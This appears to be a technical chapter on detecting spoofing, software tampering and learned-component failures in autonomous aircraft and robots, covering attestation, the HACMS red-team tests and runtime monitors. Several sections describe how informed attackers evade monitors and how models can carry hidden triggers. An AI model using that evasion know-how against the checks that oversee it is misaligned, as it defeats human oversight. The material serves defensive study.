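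Monitoring an aircraft's control performance does not detect spoofing. If a survey aircraft receives a false position that drifts at 0.5 m/s, its rotors and control surfaces still work normally, and it recovers from gusts as quickly as before. A propeller with a cracked tip, however, may disturb the controller while every position reading remains correct. An aircraft that has to detect both problems needs to check both its control performance and its position readings, and each check adds false alarms to the total.

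## Checking that the onboard software has not been altered

Physical checks cannot detect malicious code in the flight computer until the code disturbs the aircraft's motion. If those checks run on the same computer, the code can also make them report a residual of zero. The aircraft therefore needs a check on the software itself, which is difficult mainly because a compromised computer can still report that it is healthy.

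*Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) presents a test system in which an emergency vehicle, simulated except for its onboard microcontroller, asks a traffic signal for right of way. The microcontroller computes a hash of its own program, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the program changes, and sends it to a roadside computer. But an attacker who has replaced the program can make the new one send the hash of the old one. Recomputing the hash for every request doesn't help, because the altered program does the computing.

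A useful check has to start from something the attacker cannot change, called the root of trust. Every other check depends on this small piece of hardware or code being correct. It may be code that the manufacturer fixes permanently in the processor, or a separate security chip such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which signs statements with a key it never releases to the main processor.

### What start-up checks prove

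In secure boot, the permanent code checks the digital signature on the first program before running it. That program checks the next one, and so on until the flight software is running. An attacker who alters a program cannot produce a valid signature without the manufacturer's private key, so the computer refuses to start the altered version. Passing these checks proves that the holder of the key approved every program in the chain, but the programs may still contain vulnerabilities, and they may be out of date unless the boot code also rejects old releases.

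Measured boot records what the computer starts but does not block anything. Each program computes a hash of the next one before running it and sends the hash to the security chip, which updates a register:

new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the next program)

Later programs can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of their choice, so malicious software cannot erase the record that it started. Someone still has to read that record, because otherwise an aircraft with altered software takes off as usual.

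Both methods run before take-off, outside the time budget, but a restart in the air would count against it. If starting and checking the flight computer took 5 s (an invented figure), the aircraft would fly 100 m without the computer.

### Reporting to a separate verifier

Remote attestation lets another computer check the record. *RFC 9334*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, defines three roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence against a set policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. Before a flight, the survey aircraft's mission computer could be the attester and a computer on the ground the verifier. The relying party would be the program that releases the aircraft for take-off.

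The verifier sends a random number, and the security chip signs it together with the register values. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying a response the aircraft sent when its software was unaltered. The verifier then compares the signed values with reference values for approved software. A match shows which programs the computer had loaded when the chip signed, but not what has happened since.

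Nikou and colleagues measured the delay on a roadside computer with a TPM, which is larger than most flight computers. The attestation part of a decision took 33 ms on average, and the whole exchange, including the network and the vehicle's microcontroller, took 423 ms. The roadside computer produced new evidence about itself only every 2 s, and its settings tolerated gaps of up to 10 s, so the age of the evidence could matter far more than the delay. Nikou and colleagues required the decision to arrive in time and the evidence to be no older than the time the vehicle had left. Under that strict policy,

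minimum distance for a request = speed × (decision time + age of evidence)

The study used a decision time of 0.56 s, the 95th percentile of its 50 measurements. At 110 km/h, a vehicle must make its request at least 17 m before the signal if the evidence is new, 78 m if it is 2 s old and 323 m if it is 10 s old. Changing the settings is enough to produce evidence more often, but faster decisions may require new hardware.

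Suppose an intruder alters a program file on the survey aircraft and immediately starts to steer it towards the forbidden zone at 2 m/s. If attestation runs every 30 s and the result takes another 0.5 s, the result always arrives within the 40 s budget, but if attestation runs once a minute, it arrives in time in only about two cases out of three.

A check can also run repeatedly on board. In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) had the control unit of a small test car periodically hash the files of its perception software. A verified backup module was ready to take over if the files changed. This method detects changes made to the files after start-up, but an attacker who takes over the control unit can falsify the result, as in the traffic-signal example.

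### Attacks that change no stored file

An attacker can take control of software in flight without changing any stored file, even if the software passed every start-up check. Suppose the survey aircraft's radio program reserves 100 bytes of memory for a message but does not check the message's length. A longer message overwrites the neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the instruction to run next. By replacing that address, the attacker can make the program run its existing instructions in a harmful order. The file hashes remain correct, so checking them more often would not reveal the attack.

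One partial remedy is proof of execution, which shows that a particular program ran. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, note that these proofs can protect sensor data from the outset, even on a microcontroller that may be compromised. However, the proofs do not show whether an attacker diverted the program while it was running.

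Control-flow attestation records the branches a program takes, and a verifier checks them against the paths the program's code allows. A jump from the radio program into the middle of the motor control code would not match any allowed path. An attacker who changes only data can still escape detection, for example by moving a waypoint so that the program runs normally but sends the vehicle to the wrong place.

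Recording a program's control flow slows it more if it branches often. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) reports larger slowdowns for interpreters and search programs, which branch frequently, than for numerical programs with long, regular loops. Autopilots also branch frequently. In *ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the ArduCopter autopilot produced more than 3.1 million control-flow events a second. Recording all of them by existing methods increased the running time by 522%, and the drone could not fly.

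Several designs reduce this overhead. Galois' *TrackOS a Security Aware RTOS* (2013) describes a monitor that checked one slow task of an autopilot 20 times a second on the autopilot's own 16 MHz processor. *RunPBA* (2025) uses security features that some microcontrollers already have, because most of the faster alternatives require custom hardware.

*ARI* extends the check to the software's timing and to a whole mission. It divides the autopilot into isolated compartments and records full control flow only in those the designer marks as critical. Elsewhere, it records only transfers between compartments and their times. It also records the values of critical variables, so it can detect some attacks that change only data. The following figures come from simulated one-hour flights of ArduCopter on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small general-purpose computer.

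| How the software is divided | Critical part | Extra running time | Extra memory | Log for one hour | Time to verify the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hardware device | Fail-safe controller | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0.03 GB | 1.2 min |
| By hardware device | Attitude controller | 10.7% | 4.1% | 0.39 GB | 8.9 min |
| By controller | Fail-safe controller | 13.9% | 4.4% | 0.32 GB | 1.4 min |
| By controller | Attitude controller | 17.2% | 4.4% | 0.65 GB | 10.4 min |

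Wang and colleagues also flew the version with the most overhead on a real quadcopter. The 22 tasks they measured took 4 to 30% longer, and none exceeded its time limit on average. Individual runs could still have finished late, which can matter in flight control. They did analyse worst-case times for a syringe pump and an oxygen concentrator, and both met their deadlines. They tested only simpler devices like these on a microcontroller, the kind of processor in many small drones. Running time rose by up to 15.8% and memory use by 12.5%.

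The timing record can expose attacks that leave control flow intact. In one case study, Wang and colleagues simulated the jamming of three of every four satellite navigation messages. The autopilot skipped some work when a message was missing, so it issued navigation commands at irregular intervals, which can destabilise an aircraft. *ARI* recorded the irregularity and added 7.4% to the running time. It can't confirm a sensor attack, though, and a smoothly spoofed position might not change the software's control flow or timing.

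Sending the largest log in the table during the flight would take about 1.4 Mbit/s, which may be too much for a long-range datalink. A workstation needs about 10 s to verify each minute of that log, so it could keep up with the flight if the link could carry the data. *ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that makes partial checks on board and leaves the complete control-flow check to a remote verifier. In tests on robotic vehicle autopilots, the added running time stayed within real-time limits. This design suits a vehicle that may lose its link, because some protection remains on board.

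### Who verifies when the datalink is down

A second onboard computer can verify the first without a radio link. In a dissertation on attestation, Surminski presents DMA'n'Play, a separate device that reads the main computer's memory without using its processor. The check therefore does not depend on software that may be compromised, and it suits computers with strict deadlines. The device adds weight and wiring, and it needs its own root of trust and up-to-date reference values. In the survey aircraft, the flight computer could verify the mission computer, which is more exposed, but something else would have to verify the flight computer.

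Neighbouring vehicles can verify one another if they are within radio range. *DIAT* (Abera, Bahmani and colleagues, 2019) presents a scheme for groups of autonomous devices to attest the integrity of the data they exchange. A drone could then refuse a position or obstacle report from a neighbour whose software had mishandled it. But neighbours that run the same software share its vulnerabilities, and a survey aircraft flying alone has no neighbour to verify it.

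Checking the aircraft on its return needs little extra equipment and can use a full log, which is why Wang and colleagues expect operators with poor connections to collect logs at the end of the mission. This check cannot prevent a crossing into the forbidden zone, but it can stop a compromised aircraft from taking off again. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) notes that a compromised device may withhold the log to hide how the attack worked, and proposes low-cost hardware that records the program's path and handles delivery of the log. Without such hardware, a missing log should count as a failed check.

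For the survey aircraft, only the second onboard computer could reliably produce a result within 40 s. A check after the aircraft returns would still be worthwhile, because it can cover the flight in more detail than a small onboard verifier.

### The HACMS experiments

Attestation reveals that the software has changed. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested a way to limit the damage even if nobody notices the change. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme used formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, to stop an intruder in one part of the software from reaching the rest.

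The programme hired a red team of professional attackers to test two aircraft before and after the changes. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the red team easily compromised the original quadcopter in several ways. The team broke into the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly itself, within an hour. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues), the team could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

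Both aircraft had a flight computer and a mission computer, like the survey aircraft. The engineers rebuilt the mission computer's software on seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. The kernel controls which memory each program may use and which programs may exchange messages. Klein and colleagues describe proofs that the kernel's code behaves as specified and that no program can gain more access or change more data than the designers' policy allows.

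On the quadcopter, the camera and Wi-Fi software ran in a Linux virtual machine, a closed-off environment with its own operating system. A separate component held the encryption keys and checked commands from the ground, and only it could pass messages to the flight computer. An attacker who took over the camera software therefore could not read the keys or command the flight computer directly.

The red team received the design documents, source code and finished programs, but not control of the critical components. On the helicopter, it also received full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine. DARPA's case study, *HACMS*, reports that the team first had six weeks to break in from outside and failed. The team then failed to get out of the camera partition, both on the ground and in flight with two test pilots on board.

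The 2017 flight tests included a virus from a compromised USB maintenance device and rogue camera software that tried to change the helicopter's waypoints. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the attack compromised some subsystems, but not safe flight. The red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes a later public demonstration in which attackers entered an unprotected quadcopter through its camera, replaced its encryption keys and flew it to their own base. But hackers at the DEF CON security conference could not break into the protected version.

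This is strong evidence that separation works against capable attackers who know the design. It does not show that the aircraft could resist every attack. DARPA writes that the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code using formal methods. Much of the new code was in Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors, but Klein and colleagues note that using Ivory does not by itself prove that a program behaves correctly. They had no proof of the whole system's security, and the kernel proofs did not cover information leaks through program timing.

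The helicopter's flight computer ran a commercial operating system without such proofs. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. They also assumed that any command from an authorised user was legitimate, so a thief with the operator's credentials could still crash the aircraft. The guarantees also did not cover radio jamming, although the aircraft had a preset response to a lost link.

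For the survey aircraft, the most important gap is that seL4 lets the camera software send permitted messages even when their contents are false. Klein and colleagues warn that an attacker inside the camera partition can still send false data to the mission software, which has to validate it. The aircraft uses its camera to check the satellite receiver. An intruder in the camera software could report the same false motion as a spoofed receiver, and seL4 would deliver the report because the camera software is allowed to send it.

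### Attestation and monitors after HACMS

DARPA's next programme in this line, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), added components that detect problems as well as contain them. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates these components on the mission software of an uncrewed surveillance aircraft. The aircraft acts as the verifier, requesting evidence about the ground station's software, and a gate forwards messages only from stations that pass the check.

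The ground station has two attestation programs. One runs inside Linux and measures the application, but an intruder who controlled Linux could falsify its results. The second program therefore runs outside the Linux virtual machine, where seL4 protects it, and measures both Linux and the first program. An intruder who controlled Linux could not falsify the second program's results as long as seL4 and the hardware below it are sound.

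CASE also placed two monitors after the route-planning software. One raises an alert if a planned route enters a forbidden area or leaves a permitted one, and the other raises an alert if the planner stops responding. The route monitor would detect malicious planning software that sent the survey aircraft across the forbidden zone, but not the spoofing attack, which leaves the planned route unchanged.

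Cofer and colleagues report that the system resisted a variety of attacks, but they give no detection rates. They also caution that the language of the generated monitors may not suit functions with strict deadlines, because it reclaims memory automatically, which can cause unpredictable pauses. Cofer's talk *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* describes a second use, in a military helicopter, where wireless devices must pass attestation before joining the onboard network.

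By September 2025 the same line of work had reached commercial autonomy software. Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, reports that Collins Aerospace's mission software ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a surveillance mission with several aircraft. The flight was simulated, but part of the software ran on real computing hardware. Two of the applications ran in the simulator because support for several processor cores was unfinished, and a behaviour monitor and a file check were still planned. Klein and colleagues had warned that moving a whole system into one virtual machine adds no security by itself. The benefit comes when engineers then split the system into parts and limit what passes between them.

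Monitors can also come with evidence of their own reliability. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite signal, before they happened. The developers proved that the monitors' code matched its specification. They used randomised tests and measurement as evidence that the monitors would not crash or use too much time and memory. This evidence is weaker than proof, but it is more than a buyer usually receives with a monitor.

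### How the checks go wrong

A verifier needs trusted reference values as well as fresh evidence, as a 2026 draft in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* explains. The most common failure follows a software update. If the operator updates 100 survey aircraft but not the verifier's list of reference values, all 100 fail the next check with the same unfamiliar hash. That pattern suggests an outdated list, but a malicious update from the supplier would look the same, so the operator should compare the hash with one that the supplier provides through a separate channel. It is harder to notice when the list still contains an old version with a known vulnerability, because an attacker can reinstall that version and the aircraft will pass. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) warns that attestation keys and verifiers may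 be difficult to manage across large numbers of small drones.

A monitor that shares a processor with the software it monitors can fail in two ways. First, the other software may use so much processor time that the monitor runs late or not at all, leaving gaps in its reports, often when the processor is busiest. CASE prevents this by giving each program fixed time slots that seL4 enforces. Second, an intruder who controls the whole computer can keep sending good reports, so no gap appears. Nikou and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their test system, where the verifier and the program that used its result both ran on the roadside computer being checked. They recommend moving the verifier to another machine or having the traffic signal obtain the result independently.

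Even an uncompromised monitor can produce a misleading record. If the time of the last successful check is missing, a poorly written program may substitute the current time, making old evidence appear new. Nikou and colleagues instead record the time as missing. For the survey aircraft, a late or missing result should be a reason to restrict what the software may do. If it counted as a pass, an attacker could defeat the check by blocking it.

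Losing the root of trust is the most serious failure because every later check may still pass. It is a realistic concern for small drones. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026), a study of attacks that disturb a flight controller's supply voltage, notes that drones with the widely used PX4 autopilot typically run on microcontrollers without strong physical protection. Someone with access to the aircraft in a hangar might bypass the signature check or extract a key. Any warning would have to come from outside the attestation system, for example from a broken seal, two aircraft using the same key at once, or flight behaviour that does not match the approved software. The owner would then have to revoke the key and replace the affected hardware, unless the manufacturer had provided a protected way to install a new root. Reinstalling clean software would not be enough, because the attacker could still make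 altered software pass.

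## Detecting when a learned component is wrong or deceived

A learned component, such as an image recogniser or a network that turns camera pictures into robot movements, gets its behaviour from training on data. It can compute the wrong answer from an accurate picture. Physical checks do not detect this error because the camera is working, and attestation does not detect it because the approved program is running and every file hash matches.

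Suppose the survey aircraft's camera-based motion estimate comes from a neural network trained on flights over fields and woods. Fresh snow may look unlike anything in the training data, and the Department of Defense guidebook warns that the performance of such components is unknown in untested scenarios. An attacker could also paint a roof with a pattern that an optimisation program designed to make the network report false motion. Or an attacker may have tampered with the training data or an update so that the network works normally until a certain marker comes into view.

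A runtime monitor computes a score while the component runs and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The main families of monitor differ in which of these three causes they can detect.

### Confidence and disagreement

An image recogniser usually produces a raw score z for each possible label. A formula called softmax turns these into numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(z_i) ÷ (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n))

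The simplest monitor rejects an output when the network's confidence in its top label is below a threshold. If the raw scores for runway, road and river are 4, 1 and 1, the softmax function gives "runway" a confidence of 91%. But this only measures how far one label is ahead of the others, so a picture of a car park could also score 91%. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that networks are often overconfident when wrong.

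Another method measures how much a network's answers vary. If a robot's control network picks its actions partly at random, a monitor can draw eight possible actions from the same picture and use their standard deviation as the score. Drawing the samples takes time, and *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) found that three monitors of this kind, with 32 samples each, were too slow to run in real time.

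Checking whether separate networks disagree also makes an attacker's task harder. *AdROD* (2026) describes a system that generates several object detectors and measures how much they disagree. An attacker who knows about this check must both hide an object and make the detectors agree, and these aims conflict. Knowing the system's components raised the attack's success rate only moderately. However, networks trained on the same images may all make the same mistake over snow.

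### Distance from the training data

Just before its output, a network computes a list of internal numbers called features. A monitor can measure how unusual they are with the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the current list of features, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ measures how much they vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, D² is the square of its distance from the average in standard deviations. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away, so D² is 9. Seligmann and colleagues compute this distance separately for each action in a robot's planned sequence and use the largest. The method needs no examples of failure, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect.

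A monitor that rejects unfamiliar pictures can miss errors on familiar ones and reject pictures the network would have handled correctly. Dario and colleagues measured both problems with a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic pictures and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways, and it made errors on 20.2% of the test pictures. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the specified approach corridor. Another rejected pictures with extreme brightness, saturation, pixel variety or amount of edges, and a third compared the network's internal features with those from correct detections. Together they rejected 48% of the pictures that caused errors, but also 39% of those the network had handled correctly.

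Dario and colleagues then degraded the pictures. With light random noise, the picture-property monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8% of all pictures. With moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught 16% of the errors.

### Consistency over time and between sensors

Many robots plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first few, and then plan again. Successive plans overlap, and a robot in trouble often keeps changing its plan. Seligmann and colleagues average the differences between the old and new plans for the same moments and divide by the robot's speed, because a given mismatch matters more during slow, precise work. They then smooth the result:

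score = 0.9 × previous score + 0.1 × current mismatch

They tested this score and the distance score with two control networks on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per network and task. The tests covered ordinary failures, not attacks. Their measure combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected, and 1 is perfect. With one network on a block task, plan consistency reached 0.95 and distance 0.73. With the other network on a drawer task, plan consistency reached 0.83 and distance 0.90. Raising an alarm when either score indicated a failure gave 0.81 on the block task and 0.91 on the drawer task, so combining them is a reasonable choice when nobody knows which kind of failure to expect.

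Cars can compare the outputs of their camera, radar and lidar. One score squares the difference between two sensors' positions for an object and divides it by the sum of their normal error variances. If the camera puts a vehicle at 20 m and the lidar puts it at 26 m, with standard deviations of 1.5 m and 0.2 m, the score is about 16, far above the average of about 1 expected from normal errors. The comparison should come before fusion and tracking. As Zhang, Luo and colleagues explain, a false object that appears in only some frames can become continuous once the tracking software fills the gaps.

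*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) compares a robot's camera images with its joint sensor readings. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. An attacker can design a printed patch using a public model, then use the patch against a private model adapted from the public one. The patches Wang and colleagues studied disturb the model's internal representation of the robot arm, for example by resembling a second arm.

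The joint sensors, with the known shape of the arm and the camera's position, show where the arm should appear in the picture. The monitor then finds where the network's features resemble an arm and computes

score = √(sum of w_k × d_k²)

where w_k is the share of "arm-like" evidence at picture location k and d_k is its distance from the expected arm. If 80% of the evidence lies on the arm and 20% on a patch 10 units away, the score is √(0.2 × 100), or about 4.5. When the score is too high, the defence masks the suspicious parts of the picture.

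In simulation, OpenVLA, an open-source model, had a success rate of 53 to 78% without an attack, at most 10% under attack, and 40 to 75% under attack with the defence on. A real arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and 5 of 20 with a patch. With the defence on, the monitor detected the patch in all 20 trials and the arm succeeded in 16. But *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) points out that an attack can move the robot or nearby objects into positions that still cause trouble after the patch is gone.

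### Attackers who know about the monitor

Wang and colleagues also gave an attacker full knowledge of their monitor. The attacker's program searched for a patch that caused wrong movements while keeping the monitor's score low. The harder a patch was to detect, the less harm it did, and the hardest to detect had about as much effect as random noise. The test covered one attack method, one model and one set of simulated tasks, and it assumed the attacker could not falsify the joint readings. The defence does not cover patches that disguise the target object but leave the arm's appearance unchanged.

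The distance score did much worse in a similar test. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies heavily altered pictures that an image recogniser still gives their original label. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector caught every altered picture when the attacker did not know about the detector. An attacker who also minimised the distance escaped every time, even from a second detector built from different data. The distance depends only on the network and the picture, which the attacker controls. Joint readings come from outside the picture, which probably explains much of the difference.

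Even a physical check may only hinder an informed attacker. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that checks over time whether a learned maintenance predictor's output is physically plausible. On every machine, the monitor caught an attacker who made no effort to hide, and it did so before harm occurred. It caught none of the attacks by an idealised attacker who stayed within its limits, though it cut that attacker's success rate from 100% to 64%.

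### Training a detector to predict failure

The monitors described so far detect anything unusual. A failure predictor instead learns from recorded runs which internal features tend to come before a failure. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained one on robots controlled by vision-language-action models. At each step, a small network with a running memory takes in the model's features and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The data came from 3,180 runs, and the AI model Gemini labelled the time and type of each failure from video.

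Podolinsky and colleagues trained the predictor only on the part of each failed run before the failure, because otherwise it might learn to recognise a dropped bowl instead of a loosening grip. They measured the share of failures detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms at the start of each run would score 20%. In simulation, the predictor scored 68% on familiar tasks. On tasks that required a skill missing from its training, it scored 39%, compared with 30% for the best earlier learned detector. On a real robot, it scored 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones. They did not test it against an attacker.

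### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from runs that went well. The engineer records the highest score in each of n successful runs and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the score at position

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 successful flights and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new successful flight has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. Limiting false alarms to one in 1,000 successful flights this way takes at least 999 calibration flights. Seligmann and colleagues keep the threshold constant because their runs vary greatly in length, while *FailureSpot* (2026) varies it during a run to follow the score's normal rise and fall.

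The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means the new flight is as likely as any calibration flight to have the highest score, or any other rank. A new region, season or software version can break this assumption, and so can an attacker who chooses the input. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it.

Podolinsky and colleagues set a threshold that limits both false alarms and missed failures, with 90% confidence. If no threshold can meet both limits, the method returns none. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the limits. When the method returned a threshold, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for ordinary conformal methods.

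Limiting a monitor's rates of missed failures and false alarms also sets a minimum for the share of its alarms that are real, but this minimum falls as failures become rarer. If the monitor detects at least 60% of failures and raises false alarms on at most 20% of good runs, the minimum is 75% when half of all runs fail and 25% when one in ten fails.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether acting on alarms helps. They recorded 1,562 simulated runs, 262 of which failed, and restarted them from saved moments 128,340 times. When one model attempted its harder tasks, only 14 of 66 failures contained a moment from which the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding if it carried on. Adding a simple scripted recovery increased this to 34. A learned detector with a threshold set for 5% false alarms gave false alarms on 26.5% of successful runs in held-out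 data.

The highest false-alarm rate at which stopping and resetting the robot pays for itself is

(failures ÷ successes) × share of failures detected × cost saved per detection ÷ cost of a false alarm

For a simpler monitor that checked for lack of progress, the ratio of failures to successes was 0.159, and the monitor detected 88% of failures. Stopping a failing run early saved the equivalent of about 0.09 resets, while a false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24. The monitor would therefore break even at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that caught every failure early would break even at only 2 to 3.3% on the two main sets of tasks.

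None of the monitors clearly beat doing nothing on those tasks, although the learned detector saved money in three of six tests with a deliberately weakened robot that failed more often. Every failure in the study was a simulated robot running out of time, so missing one cost little. Many more false alarms are acceptable for an aircraft that might crash, provided that its response to them is safe.

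### Which monitors detect an altered model

File checks detect a model that someone replaces after approval, but not tampered training data or a malicious update from the supplier, because in both cases the supplier has signed the altered model. None of the experiments above used a deliberately altered model, so the last column of this table is inferred from how the monitors work.

| Monitor | Unfamiliar conditions | Crafted input | Altered model |
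|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Unreliable, because networks can be confidently wrong | Weak, because the attacker can aim for high confidence | Weak, because tampering can also raise confidence |
| Disagreement between networks | Useful if the networks make different errors | Harder to evade, as *AdROD* found | Useful only if the other networks are unaltered |
| Distance from training data | Good for visible changes, with many false alarms | Failed against an informed attacker | Weak if the altered data also set the normal range |
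| Comparison with an independent sensor | Good if the other sensor still works | Good if the attack changes the quantity compared | Good, because the cause of the error doesn't matter |
| Trained failure predictor | Moderate, and weaker on new tasks | Untested by Podolinsky and colleagues | Doubtful, because it reads the altered model's features |

To detect an altered update, an operator could run the old and new networks on the same recorded flights and investigate where their outputs differ. This would miss a hidden trigger that never appears in the recordings. The most useful protection during flight is therefore an independent sensor that measures the quantity the network estimates, if the aircraft has one.

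### The survey aircraft over water

Engineers have used cameras to detect satellite spoofing for years. *UAVs Path Deviation Attacks* (2021) describes a test in which a small drone detected it in about 5 s on average by comparing the camera's speed with the receiver's. PX4's *Optical Flow*, part of the documentation for an open-source autopilot, describes the usual equipment, a downward camera with a downward distance sensor:

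speed = height × image shift in radians per second

At a height of 100 m, a sideways speed of 2 m/s shifts the image by 0.02 radians a second. According to *Long Distance GNSS-Denied Visual Inertial Navigation* (2023), visual navigation needs enough light and texture, a mostly motionless scene and overlap between images. Water can break two of these conditions, because calm water has little texture and waves move.

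Ingenuity, NASA's Mars helicopter, probably crashed because of a similar problem in January 2024. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that about 20 s into the flight, the navigation system could not find enough features on smooth sand ripples. The resulting navigation errors led to a high sideways speed at touchdown, and the rotor blades broke. ArduPilot's *Optical Flow Sensor Testing and Setup* tells pilots that they will have "little warning" if the camera's speed estimates are bad.

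Suppose the survey aircraft's network estimates no sideways motion over a calm lake, and a spoofer starts pushing the aircraft towards the forbidden zone at 2 m/s. The receiver also shows no sideways motion, so the camera appears to confirm the false signal. If the software averages the camera's 0 with the inertial unit's −2 m/s, the residual falls from 2 to 1 m/s. With the cumulative-sum settings b = 1 and h = 5, the average wait for an alarm rises from 6 s to about 38 s, and roughly a third of such attacks are not detected within the 40 s budget.

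A distance monitor could detect the water. If edges normally cover 30% of the picture with a standard deviation of 5 points, and over water they cover 10%, D² is 16. The designers might then add pictures of water to the training data to stop the alarms. The monitor would then accept water as normal, but the network would still have nothing to track. The aircraft therefore also needs a direct measure of whether the picture contains enough trackable detail, such as a count of features matched between frames.

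Once the monitor raises an alarm, the software should discard the camera's estimate, which leaves only the inertial unit. *Not Losing Your Way* (2026) notes that inertial data cannot guarantee a reliable position for long without visual features. Suppose the unit's speed error grows by 0.02 m/s every second, in the direction that hides the attack. Ignoring noise, the aircraft detects an attack that starts at the shore in about 5 s, and one that starts 20 s later in 10 s. If the attack starts more than about 28 s (560 m) past the shore, the sum never reaches the threshold and the aircraft never detects it. An error in the opposite direction causes a false alarm after about 72 s with no attack.

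An attacker with a map can time the spoofing for when the aircraft is over the lake and its camera is not working. If the lake is 1,200 m wide, the aircraft crosses it in 60 s. A spoofer who starts the drift 28 s into the crossing and stops it at the far shore moves the aircraft 64 m towards the zone. The camera then works again, but the error is now constant and leaves no residual, so the aircraft needs a known landmark to detect it.

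## Telling an attack from a fault

Suppose the survey aircraft checks its reported position against a landmark and finds an error of 64 m. Either a broken receiver or a spoofed one could cause this error, but the two need different remedies. Switching to an identical spare fixes most random breakdowns, but an attacker can defeat the spare in the same way as the original.

An attacker can also watch how the aircraft responds and adapt, for example by jamming the datalink once the aircraft turns for home, whereas a broken receiver seldom gets worse because of the response. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, warn that a wrong classification can lead to the wrong remedy and severe disruption. An owner who mistakes a loose antenna cable for spoofing may ground a whole fleet.

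### Finding the affected part

One residual shows only that two sources disagree. To find out which is wrong, engineers compute several residuals that react to different sensors. *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) reviews this research and reports that a good residual should react to one fault and not to the others. It also describes a wheeled robot with a separate Kalman filter for each type of failure, such as a bad wheel encoder, tyre or gyroscope.

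The survey aircraft has three sources for its sideways speed, which give three comparisons. Each source, if it alone is wrong, produces a different pattern:

| Comparison | Receiver wrong | Camera wrong | Inertial unit wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver and camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Receiver and inertial unit | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Camera and inertial unit | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

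During the 2 m/s attack, the receiver reports 0 and the other two report −2 m/s, which matches the receiver's column. Voting gives the same answer because the middle of the three values is −2 m/s, which makes the receiver the outlier.

Both methods work only if at most one source is wrong. Over the calm lake, the camera also reports 0, so the software would identify the inertial unit as wrong when it is the only source that is right. The software has to discard the camera's estimate before comparing the sources, and it then cannot tell from the remaining two which one is wrong. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, small drones typically lack the sensors for a robust comparison and have to rely on simple signal checks that a sophisticated spoofer can evade.

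### DeLorean's diagnosis

Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, present a system called DeLorean that identifies the affected sensors after a separate detector raises an alarm. It links each quantity the vehicle estimates to a sensor, for example altitude to the barometer and rotation to the gyroscope. It then looks at four consecutive values of each quantity and computes two changes:

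latest change = |value now − value one step ago|

earlier change = |value two steps ago − value three steps ago|

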